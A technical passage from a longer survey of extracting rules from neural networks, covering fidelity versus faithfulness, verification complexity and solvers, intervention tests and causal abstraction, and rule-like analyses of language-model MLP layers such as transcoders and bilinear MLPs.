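The curve x·sin(x) is a sanity check, since no straight line can fit it. The insurance result is more surprising because the surrogate imitates the network closely but predicts costs less accurately than a linear model fitted without using the network. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over a linear model lies in the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate leaves out.

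This explains why the surrogate is worse than the network, but not why it is worse than the ordinary linear model. The best linear fit to the network differs from the best linear fit to the data by the linear part of the network's errors. If the figures come from the same data, that part accounts for 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11 of the variance in costs, out of 0.13 for all the network's errors. A linear correction would then have removed most of the network's error, which suggests that this network was poorly trained. The size of the gap may therefore not be typical.

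For the California Housing data, Eshbaugh trained a network with 128 hidden units on the middle 80% of homes by income and tested it on the rest. In the lowest tenth, λ fell from about 0.65 to 0.29. In the highest tenth, λ stayed at about 0.65, but the network became less accurate than the surrogate. The network's typical error rose from 0.52 in the middle group to 0.93 in the highest tenth, while the surrogate's rose from 0.72 to 0.84. Measuring fidelity alone would therefore not have shown that the network had become unreliable in the highest tenth.

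Another useful check is to retrain the network from different random starting weights and extract rules again. Each set of rules may match its own network closely but disagree with the other sets, as with Schaaf and colleagues' short Titanic trees. Treating one of those trees as a description of who survived would be reading too much into a single training run.

*Unifying VXAI* notes that different models may learn different but valid rationales, so rules that differ between retrained networks don't prove that the extraction method is bad. Repeating the extraction on the same network with new samples isolates the variation caused by the method. Burger ran a similar test on a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) that classified census records, using linear models to explain 250 individual cases. Drawing new samples from the same nearby records left the average disagreement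 between the linear models and the forest unchanged, but the feature with the largest weight changed in 8% of cases. Two explanations can therefore approximate a model equally well and still give the most weight to different features.

### Proving that a rule holds for every input

Ruling out rare exceptions to a rule takes a proof, because sampling can miss them. Wurm proves that deciding whether a given rule holds for a given ReLU network on every input is co-NP-complete. Problems in the class co-NP have short, quickly checkable evidence whenever the answer is no, which here is a counterexample to the rule. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. No method is known to be fast in every case, and none can be unless P = NP.

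The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a question about a rule. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the puzzle is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them at once. Wurm builds a network as follows, where f is a small ReLU circuit that replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1:

1. Each variable of the formula becomes an input x between 0 and 1.
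2. Each variable gets two units, f(2x − 1) for "true" and f(1 − 2x) for "false". At most one of them can be above 0.
3. Each clause gets a unit that computes f(sum of the three units it mentions). This can reach 1 only if at least one of the three is above 0.
4. With q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clause units − (q − 1)). It reaches 1 only if every clause unit is at 1.

The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is true exactly when no choice of true and false satisfies the formula. If a choice does satisfy it, setting the inputs to 1 for true and 0 for false gives an output of 1. Otherwise, the output never reaches 1. A fast method for checking this one short rule on any ReLU network would therefore solve 3SAT fast.

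Wurm shows that the problem is no harder than co-NP by using, as evidence against a false rule, a list of which ReLU units are on at a counterexample and which of the rule's inequalities hold there. With the on/off pattern fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly finds an actual input. Finding the right pattern among the many possible ones is hard. The result is the same for conjunctive, oblique and M-of-N rules and for rules about direction, so restricting the conditions to single features doesn't make the worst case easier.

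Wurm also studies sets of rules independently of any particular network. A set is consistent if some network satisfies all of its rules, and exhaustive if the rules allow at most one output for every input. "If x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x is between −1 and 1, the output is 1" are inconsistent because they contradict each other at x = 0. They are also not exhaustive, because they don't determine the output at x = 2. For conjunctive, oblique and M-of-N rules, deciding whether a set is consistent is co-NP-hard, and so is deciding whether it is exhaustive. Both questions are trivial for rules about direction. Such rules are always consistent, because any network with a constant output satisfies them, and never exhaustive, because that constant can have any value.

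Wurm also proves that if a finite set of conjunctive, oblique and M-of-N rules is both consistent and exhaustive, the only network that obeys it has a constant output. If the output varied, there would be a small box of inputs in which the output has a slope and each rule's condition is either true everywhere or false everywhere. Wurm builds a second network that rearranges the output values inside this box and changes nothing outside it. Every value the second network produces in the box already occurred there, so both networks obey every rule in the set, which contradicts the assumption that the set is exhaustive.

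The theorem concerns exact output values, so rules can still reproduce a network's classifications. The five rules for the example network, together with "otherwise no", determine the class of every input but not the output sum. The theorem also doesn't apply when a rule's conclusion is a formula in the inputs, like the linear functions at the ends of EC-DT's branches.

### Small networks and modern solvers

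Wurm's result means that some combinations of network and rule are very hard to check, but a particular one may not be. The example network has only 16 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. A network with nine hidden ReLUs has at most 512 on/off patterns, which a computer can also go through. Having few input features also limits the number of patterns.

Larger networks need a better strategy. Validity interval analysis can prove a rule without going through the patterns, but it is inconclusive when its intervals are too wide. Many modern solvers start from similar bounds and then use branch and bound. If the bounds don't show whether the rule holds, the solver splits the input range in two, or treats a unit being on and being off as separate cases, and then checks each part with new bounds.

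In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe the tasks that such solvers now attempt. Each task has a condition on the input and a claim about the output, like an extracted rule. One set of 186 tasks uses networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. When researchers first checked these properties, some took days and some never finished, but the competition allows only 116 seconds for each. Another set uses sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 hidden ReLUs. The solver has 20 seconds to decide whether every input within given ranges is classified as "positive", which amounts to checking a conjunctive rule. A third set encodes random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, much as Wurm's proof does. The organizers know the right answers in advance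 and use them to catch faulty solvers.

Image classifiers are harder to check. The solver that won the competition, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks on six such networks, and it failed to finish 5% of them overall and 14% on one network. These networks were trained to be easier to verify, and each task covered only changes to one image of at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. An extracted rule usually covers a much larger part of the input space, where more units can switch on and off, so success on these tasks doesn't show that a solver could check broad rules for the same networks.

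To prove that a rule list matches a network on every input, one must check each rule and the default. The example network needs six checks, the last being "if none of the five conditions holds, then no". *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls a match on every input functional equivalence, as opposed to empirical fidelity on a finite set of points. A failed check produces a counterexample, which helps to repair the list but doesn't show how common such inputs are.

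Solvers can also compare a pruned or retrained network with the original on every input. In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) used a general-purpose solver to check whether two networks give sufficiently similar outputs, by translating the question into logical constraints. The answers are reliable, but network size seriously limits the method.

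Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that for an input extremely close to a boundary, the result may depend on the software and the order of its calculations. A proven rule can therefore fail for such an input when the network runs on a computer.

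## Testing whether the rules describe how the network decides

Even a proof that the rules match the network's answers on every input doesn't show that the network reaches those answers by the steps in the rules. Testing whether it does means changing something inside the network.

Other papers use different names for this distinction between fidelity and faithfulness. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's steps match the model's internal mechanisms. For rule extraction, *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses the terms external and internal fidelity, and notes that internal fidelity is hard to assess.

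### Equal answers from different steps

Three different rules each match the example network on 13 of the 16 inputs: "at least 2 of a, b, c, d", "at least 2 of a, b, c, but not both c and d", and "at least 2 of a, b, d, but not both c and d". Fidelity is therefore no basis for choosing between the first two, even though d can only count towards a yes in the first and only against a yes in the second.

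Such ties are common in real data. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents a method that lists every small decision tree that performs almost as well as the best one on a dataset. When a pedagogical method fits a tree to a network's outputs, it similarly picks one of many trees that match those outputs almost equally well.

Correlated features make the problem worse, because an explanation can use one in place of another. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the data. The model outputs yes when x₂ is at least 0, and the explanation gives yes when x₁ is at least 0. The explanation has 100% fidelity, yet it omits the only feature the model uses.

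Lakkaraju and Bastani then tried this on records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. Their classifier was itself a set of rules, so that people could read it. Law students had told them that a bail decision should consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates but ignore race and gender. The classifier used race and gender and left out the other two. Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote three explanations of it, showed one to each of 41 of the students, and asked whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

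| What the student saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who would trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences are large. The experiment shows that an explanation with 98% fidelity can still mislead. It doesn't show how often ordinary rule extraction misleads by accident, because the researchers designed two of the explanations to mislead.

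One remedy is to change a single feature and compare the effects on the explanation and the model. In the two-feature proof, moving x₁ from 1 to −1 while x₂ stays at 1 flips the explanation's output but not the model's. This still measures fidelity, but on inputs that don't occur in the data. The five exact rules match the example network on all 16 inputs, so only changing the hidden units, not the features, can expose a fault in them.

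### Changing a hidden unit

In an intervention test, researchers force a hidden unit to a chosen value, use the rules to predict the network's new answer, and compare the prediction with the answer the network gives.

According to SUBSET's on/off rules for the example network, the output always equals h1 and h2 never matters. Take an input with exactly one of a and b on and both c and d on. There h1 is 0.731, h2 is 0.881 and the output sum is −0.64, a no. Now force h2 to 0 and leave h1 alone:

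6 × 0.731 − 4 × 0 − 1.5 = 2.89

The answer flips to yes, so h2 does matter. On this input, h2 is the only reason for the no.

The same test can reveal errors in a tree that C4.5 has fitted to recorded activations. Such a tree captures correlations in the sample, which may not reflect causes. With the two inputs of the kind just described missing from its table, C4.5 stopped at "if h1 > 0.25, then yes". For the recorded input with only a and c on, changing h2 to 0.881, its value on the recorded input with only c and d on, lowers the output sum from 0.29 to −2.76. The answer becomes no, although h1 hasn't changed. The intervention shows that the rule omits h2, a unit the network uses, without requiring either of the missing inputs.

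A fitted tree can also include a unit that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose the example network had a third hidden unit, h3, with the same incoming weights as h1 but an outgoing weight of 0. The two activations would be equal on every input, so C4.5 could split on either one. A rule with the condition "h3 > 0.25" would have the same fidelity as one with the same condition on h1, but changing h3 would not change the output.

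### Which methods follow the network's steps

Exact conversion by on/off pattern does best by this standard, because the branches of EC-DT's tree follow the network's own calculation. The tree can also predict the effects of some interventions. For a big red tomato, both hidden units of the ripeness network are 1 and the output sum is 1. Forcing n2 to 0 lowers the sum to 0, so the answer changes to "not ripe". The branch "n1 on, n2 off" gives the same result, but EC-DT deletes it because no real tomato reaches it. Testing interventions with the tree therefore requires keeping the branches that EC-DT would delete.

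Lal and Mithal call the output of NN2Rules a complete decomposition of the network. This fairly describes the intermediate rules, which record each unit's linear function. But the final rule, "if red and big, then ripe", no longer mentions the units, so it doesn't identify any unit to intervene on.

ECLAIRE takes a majority vote over rules from all the layers, which is further from the network's computation, where each layer passes its result to the next. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare pooling the layers to a random forest, where combining many views of the data reduces overfitting. That is a good reason to expect accurate predictions, but not a reason to think the rules describe the network's steps.

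SUBSET and MofN have the opposite weakness. They keep the network's structure but round its activations. The result for h2 shows how much distortion this rounding can cause.

### A correct rule set that fails

The five exact rules for the example network amount to a program with one intermediate step:

1. Let E be true if exactly one of c and d is on.
2. Answer yes if a and b are both on, or if at least one of them is on and E is true.

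This program is right on all 16 inputs. If a hidden unit stored E, copying that unit's activation from one input to another should have the same effect as copying the value of E.

When only a and c are on, E is true and the answer is yes. The test replaces the value of h2 on this input with its value from an input where c and d are both off. E is false on that second input, so the program predicts that the answer will change to no. In the network, h2 falls from 0.119 to 0.002, the output sum rises from 0.29 to 0.76, and the answer stays yes.

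With 16 inputs to copy to and 16 to copy from, there are 256 such swaps:

| Input that receives the new h2 | Swaps | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| a and b both off, or both on | 128 | 128 |
| exactly one of a and b on | 128 | 88 |
| all | 256 | 216 (84%) |

The 84% is misleadingly high, because the value of E doesn't affect the program's answer when a and b are equal. Of the 64 swaps that should change the answer, only 32 do.

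h1 doesn't store E either. Copying h1 from the input with only a and b on to the input with nothing on gives an output sum of 3.77, a yes. The program predicts a no, because E is false and neither a nor b is on.

The tree with cuts at 0.25 and 0.8 for h1 and 0.5 for h2 predicts all of these swaps correctly, whether h1 or h2 is copied. Merging its rules into conditions on the inputs produced the five exact rules, which kept 100% fidelity but lost faithfulness. This is a reason to keep the layers separate, as *xDNN(ASP)* does.

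### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention copies an activation from the network's run on one input, the source, into its run on another, the base. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the network and the proposed program give the same answer.

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind the test. It compares a network with a simpler program whose intermediate variables correspond to parts of the network. The program is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the program always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a part of the network passes this test only if it influences the output. A tree fitted to activations can include parts that have no such influence.

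Often no single unit corresponds to a variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny network for "p and q" as an example. Its two hidden units hold the two inputs after a rotation by 20°, and the answer is true if

h1 + h2 − 1.8 > 0

For p = 0 and q = 1, the hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94. Copying p from an input where both are 1 should make the answer true. But copying only h1 from that input gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still false, because the value of p is spread over both hidden units. If we rotate the activations back by 20°, copy the first coordinate, and then undo the rotation, the answer becomes true as predicted.

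Their method, distributed alignment search, finds such a rotation by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. They tested it on an MLP with three layers of ReLUs that had learned to compare pairs. The input consists of four objects w, x, y and z, and the answer is true if both pairs match (w = x and y = z) or neither does. The question was whether the network first works out "w = x" and "y = z", as a person might. With 16 units per layer and eight dimensions for each variable, the interchange accuracy was:

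| What the layer is supposed to store | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether w = x and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| only whether w = x | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| the first object, w | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

In the first layer, the network behaves exactly like the two-step program on the swaps used both to train the rotation and to test it. A search over groups of individual units in that layer reached only 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A decompositional method that writes rules unit by unit would therefore probably miss the two comparisons, even though they are present in the layer.

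Rotation doesn't help with the condition "exactly one of c and d" in the example network. The output is a weighted sum of h1 and h2, so copying along any single direction changes the sum in proportion to the copied value. For a given base, a single cut-off therefore separates the sources that lead to a yes from those that lead to a no. But inputs with exactly one 1 in each pair have the activations (0.378, 0.119), which lie inside the quadrilateral with corners at (0.002, 0.002), (0.881, 0.002), (0.993, 0.881) and (0.047, 0.881). No straight cut can separate that point from all four corners, which come from inputs where c and d are equal.

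### What a high score leaves open

A single accuracy figure, like a single fidelity figure, doesn't show where in the input space the failures lie, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out. This applies to the 84% for the example network. *PLOT* (2026) adds that even high accuracy supports the match only for the pairs tested.

Interventions can also put the network into states that no real input produces. On the 16 inputs, h2 never exceeds 0.881. With a and b on and c and d off, raising h2 to 0.881 leaves the answer at yes, with a sum of 0.26. Raising it to 1 lowers the sum to −0.22 and changes the answer to no, but no input produces that activation. Copying activations from real inputs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the copied values can form combinations that never occur, such as h1 = 0.731 with h2 = 0.002. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions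 on neural networks* (2025) found unnatural activations with three popular intervention methods, including distributed alignment search. Such states are fair tests of a claim about what the output unit does with h2, but someone who only wants to predict the network's answers to real inputs can reasonably ignore them.

A more basic difficulty is that a flexible enough search can find almost any rules in a network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on pairs of objects but replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. Accuracy was now close to perfect in all three layers, so the test no longer showed that the comparisons sit in the first layer. Accuracy was above 80% even on an untrained MLP with random weights, and this was measured on new swaps, so memorization can't explain it. They also prove that, under fairly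 mild assumptions, any program that solves a task matches any network that solves it if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complex. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) stresses that this result holds only for completely unconstrained translations. But there is no agreed limit on how complex a translation may be.

Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't solve the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces the remaining trouble to combining two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some feature and one that steers the output. For example, we can add to the example network a fifth input e and a unit h3 that copies e but has no outgoing weight, so the network ignores e. We then treat the direction halfway between h1 and h3 as the place where e is stored. If a, b, c and d are all off and we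 copy the value along this direction from an input with e on to one with e off, half of the difference in h3 is added to h1, which rises from 0.002 to 0.502. The output sum goes from −1.50 to 1.50, so e seems to control the answer. *Parasite Features* reports such false features in language models, in tasks on grammar and two-digit addition.

Several programs can also pass at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three units on XOR and searched it exhaustively. For two candidate programs, they found 159 ways to match the program's variables to the units with perfect interchange accuracy. They also found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, each of which could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. When they varied the width of the layers from two to five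 units, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks across these sizes had exactly one. XOR has only four inputs, so a wrong program has few chances to fail, and networks trained on several logic gates at once allowed fewer explanations.

An intervention test is therefore better at refuting rules than at confirming them. A single failed swap showed that h2 doesn't store "exactly one of c and d". A perfect score is the strongest evidence for the rules when the researcher matched rules to units before the test, as decompositional methods do, instead of searching for a match that passes.

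### Must an imperfect explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation that matched everything the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original, so any other explanation is wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation or the model.

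The first step of Rudin's argument overlooks rules that are exact but unreadable. The full list from NN2Rules, for example, could replace its network, but a person would still need a summary to understand it. The second step is too pessimistic about the rules' answers, because anyone who has both the rules and the network can run them on the same case and see whether they agree. Rudin's argument is strongest when the rules match the network's answer but give the wrong reason for it, because this check can't detect that error.

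Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, so a model that imitates COMPAS well could use race even if COMPAS doesn't. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can read directly. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes, found by CORELS, predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors.

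Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, start from nearly the same premise but reach a different conclusion. They argue that an interpretation is an approximation, so it loses information and must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. If one counterexample is enough to call a method unfaithful, every method will fail, and the test is of little use. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and in which parts of the input space. They leave open how to measure this. One candidate is interchange accuracy, calculated separately for each region of the input space. For the example program with E, it is 100% when a and b are equal and 69% when they differ.

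They also warn against asking people whether an explanation seems right, because that only measures how plausible it is. The intensive-care doctor who found Wu and colleagues' tree for ventilation sensible was judging whether the tree made medical sense, not whether the network decides that way. Their other warning is against trusting a model because its designers call it inherently interpretable. This matters little for a rule list that makes the decisions itself, since the rules are the computation. It does matter for Bern2Edge's student network, because the rules only approximate that network.

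Jacovi and Goldberg say that using fidelity to test faithfulness relies on the assumption that models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The example network shows that the same predictions can come from different reasoning, since the tree over its hidden units and the program with E give the same 16 answers by different steps. The other half of the assumption is safer, because if the rules and the network give different answers to an input, the rules can't fully describe how the network handled it. Low fidelity is therefore evidence against faithfulness, but high fidelity is not enough to establish it.

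Rudin's argument supports replacing the network with the extracted rules when they are accurate enough, and otherwise presenting them only as a summary of the network's answers. Jacovi and Goldberg's position allows imperfect rules to be used alongside the network, provided that tests show where the rules hold. A developer looking for a fault can work with rules that are faithful in most regions, because a wrong lead only wastes some time, but a defendant who asks why the network refused bail needs an exact rule for that one decision.

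## Extracting rules from the MLP layers of language models

Language models also contain MLPs, which are far larger than any discussed so far. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which represent each token by a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information between tokens, and then an MLP with one hidden layer processes each token's vector separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that the MLPs hold about two-thirds of a transformer's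 parameters.

### Why the classical procedure doesn't carry over

The inputs to these MLPs have no names, unlike those of a diagnosis network, where each input is a finding that a doctor recognizes. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the input to an MLP is 1,024 numbers from the residual stream, so a reader can't tell what a rule such as "if number 317 is above 0.4" means.

The hidden units are hard to name as well, because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network with more concepts to represent than units to hold them stores the concepts as overlapping directions. For example, two units whose activations can be negative can store three concepts:

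- A as (0.71, 0.71)
- B as (−0.97, 0.26)
- C as (0.26, −0.97)

The first unit is positive for both A and C, and the second for both A and B. A ReLU unit in the next layer can pick out A by giving each of these two units a weight of 0.71. It then receives 1 for A and −0.5 for B or C, which the ReLU cuts to 0. If A and B occur together, its input drops to 0.5, so the scheme works best for concepts that rarely coincide. The next layer can therefore use A, but a person who writes one rule per unit will find no unit that responds only to A.

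The remaining obstacle is the size of the MLPs. Each MLP in that model has 4,096 hidden units, and a typical token activates between 10% and 50% of them. SUBSET can't search the combinations of that many units, and merging rules as DeepRED does would also be infeasible.

Researchers have therefore mostly given up on extracting a complete list of rules. Instead, they look for individual conditions with a known effect in the original model, in a substitute for one of its layers, or in a model designed to be easier to read.

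| Approach | What plays the part of the condition | What plays the part of the conclusion | What has to be trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value memories | text patterns that activate a unit | words that the unit's outgoing weights favour | nothing |
| Transcoders | a weighted sum in a substitute layer is above a threshold | a direction added to the residual stream | the substitute layer |
| Bilinear MLPs | two input features are present together | a change in one output feature | a new model |
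| Weight-sparse transformers | the few inputs connected to a unit | the few places the unit writes to | a new model |

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva and colleagues wrote the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its hidden units:

output = Σ ReLU(x · kᵢ) vᵢ + bias

Here x is the token's vector, the key kᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i, and the value vᵢ holds its outgoing weights. The key determines which inputs activate the unit, and the value is what the unit adds to the residual stream. The unit can be read as the rule "if the text matches this pattern, make these next words more likely".

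Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 text beginnings that most activated each of 160 units from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They found at least one pattern for every unit and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly about wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often about meaning, such as text about television shows.

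The conclusions were harder to confirm. Multiplying a value by the model's output weights gives a score for each word in the vocabulary. The top-scoring word matched the actual next word in the unit's strongest example for almost no units in layers 1 to 10, and for at most 3.5% of units in higher layers. That 3.5% is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it leaves most units without a confirmed conclusion. In one of the clearest cases, a unit in layer 15 favours "each", which was the next word in 68% of its 50 strongest examples, including "But when bees and wasps resemble".

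Geva and colleagues didn't test whether the model would still work if the patterns replaced the layer, but their other results suggest it wouldn't. In at least 68% of cases, the word that a layer ranked highest was not the top-ranked word of any single unit in it, so the layer's output comes from adding up hundreds of small contributions. The patterns also describe only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly.

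### Transcoders

If the layer's own units have too many meanings, one can train a wider layer with cleaner units to do the same job. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, call such a substitute a transcoder. It is itself an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLUs, and its hidden units are known as features. Training minimizes

(squared distance between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output) + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

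The second term keeps most features at zero for any given token. Transcoders can be very wide, with 163,840 features per layer in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

Each feature amounts to an oblique rule. If the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias is above 0, it adds its outgoing weights to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. The rule becomes readable through two calculations that use only weights:

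- The product of a feature's incoming weights with the vector for each token in the vocabulary shows which tokens activate it directly. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.
- The product of one feature's outgoing weights with a later feature's incoming weights shows how strongly the first promotes the second. This number is the same for every input. Multiplied by the first feature's activation, it gives the contribution on a particular input.

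Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by working out what features do without looking at the text that activates them. One of these was feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On one hidden example, the largest contributions came from features for a semicolon at the current token, a year one token back, a surname two tokens back and an opening parenthesis six tokens back. This suggests the rule:

if the token is a semicolon, and a year, a surname and an opening parenthesis come shortly before it, then feature 355 is active

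In other words, the feature detects semicolons between citations. The researchers then looked at the text that activated it most strongly, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is good evidence that the feature responds to citations when it is strongly active. It is weaker evidence that all the conditions joined by "and" in the rule must hold, because their contributions are added together and a large one might make up for a missing one.

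To measure how closely a transcoder matches the original layer, the researchers replaced the layer with the transcoder and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which are similar networks trained to reproduce a layer's activations instead of its calculation. With the same number of active features, transcoders did as well or better. In a blind rating of 50 transcoder features, 41 had a clear pattern.

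Researchers have since applied transcoders to much larger models. The largest in this literature, with 32 billion parameters, appears in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which uses transcoders to compare a reasoning model with its base model.

### A return to the model's own units

A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately without using the same mechanism (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined how far this applies to 13 published transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Many of the transcoders' features were near-copies of single units in the original layer. In the late layers of the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, these copies accounted for 37% of the features and 83% of all feature activations.

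The other features look less like discoveries about the model. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with a million features twice from different random starting weights, only about 22,000 features appeared both times, and roughly half of those were copies of units. They also measured how closely the transcoder's responses to small changes in the input matched the original layer's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored only about 0.3, as did the copies alone, while the remaining features alone scored 0.05.

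They then tried a much simpler substitute that keeps only the most active units of the original layer, around 50 per token, and corrects the result with a trained linear map. It reproduced the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but it changed the model's predictions less. Evidently, some of the transcoder's extra accuracy in reproducing the output makes no difference to the predictions.

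Transcoders still have an advantage for narrow concepts. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to its phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best single unit almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that Gemma 3 4B represents "red" in one translation task with three units that each have other meanings, so superposition remains.

Other work supports the return to ordinary units. The conclusion of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is in its title. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "have" instead of "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Their score is the model's preference for the correct form. They freeze units at their average activation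 and calculate

faithfulness = (score with only the chosen units working − score with none working) / (score with all working − score with none working)

Completeness has the same formula, but with the chosen units frozen and all the others working. Ideally, faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0, meaning that the chosen units can do the task and the others can't. About 200 units came close to both values. The result covers four simple sentence patterns, and it is a list of units without a condition for each.

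*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) introduces MechaRule, a method that learns symbolic rules for when a model succeeds or fails at a task. It then uses these rules to search for the units responsible by switching off groups of units. MechaRule is the nearest equivalent to classical rule extraction, but each rule set covers only one task.

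### Bilinear MLPs

Many recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a non-linear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, removed that function, so a unit's activation is simply

(w · x) × (v · x)

Multiplying this out gives each output of the layer as a sum of terms q × xₐ × x_b, where each q depends only on the weights. The strength of the interaction between any two inputs to a bilinear layer is therefore a single fixed number, whereas in the example network the strength of the interaction between c and d depends on a and b.

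There are still far too many pairs to read, so Pearce and colleagues rewrite the sum for a chosen output as

λ₁(u₁ · x)² + λ₂(u₂ · x)² + …

where each uᵢ is an input direction (an eigenvector) and λᵢ is its weight (an eigenvalue). With all its terms, this is exactly equal to the original. If a few λ are much larger than the rest, one can keep those and drop the others.

Their main example comes from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature becomes active when the current word is a negation such as "not" and the text so far points to a negative word. It then makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Neither input has much effect alone, so the rule is a conjunction. Written with n for the negation and s for the negative sentiment, it is

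n × s = ((n + s)² − (n − s)²) / 4

The two squares cancel to 0 if only one input is 1, and the result is 1 if both are. A pure "and" therefore has two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign. Pearce and colleagues found two dominant eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66.

The two-term formula had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. It therefore accounts for about 44% of the variation across all inputs and 58% on active ones (the squares of the correlations). The rule captures the main idea, but much of the feature's activity comes from terms that it drops. In three models with up to 16 layers, most features, when active, had a correlation above 0.75 with their own two-term formulas.

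Bilinear models predict text about as well as ordinary ones given the same training time, and slightly worse given the same amount of data. However, the method can't explain an existing model that has another kind of MLP. It also needs named input and output features, which in deeper models come from sparse autoencoders and so depend on a dataset. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) later used the same algebra to describe activations, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) reviews a method that extends it to a whole transformer, written as one tensor, though the tensor changes with every input.

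### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the units themselves simpler. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A unit with only a few connections is less able to combine unrelated concepts.

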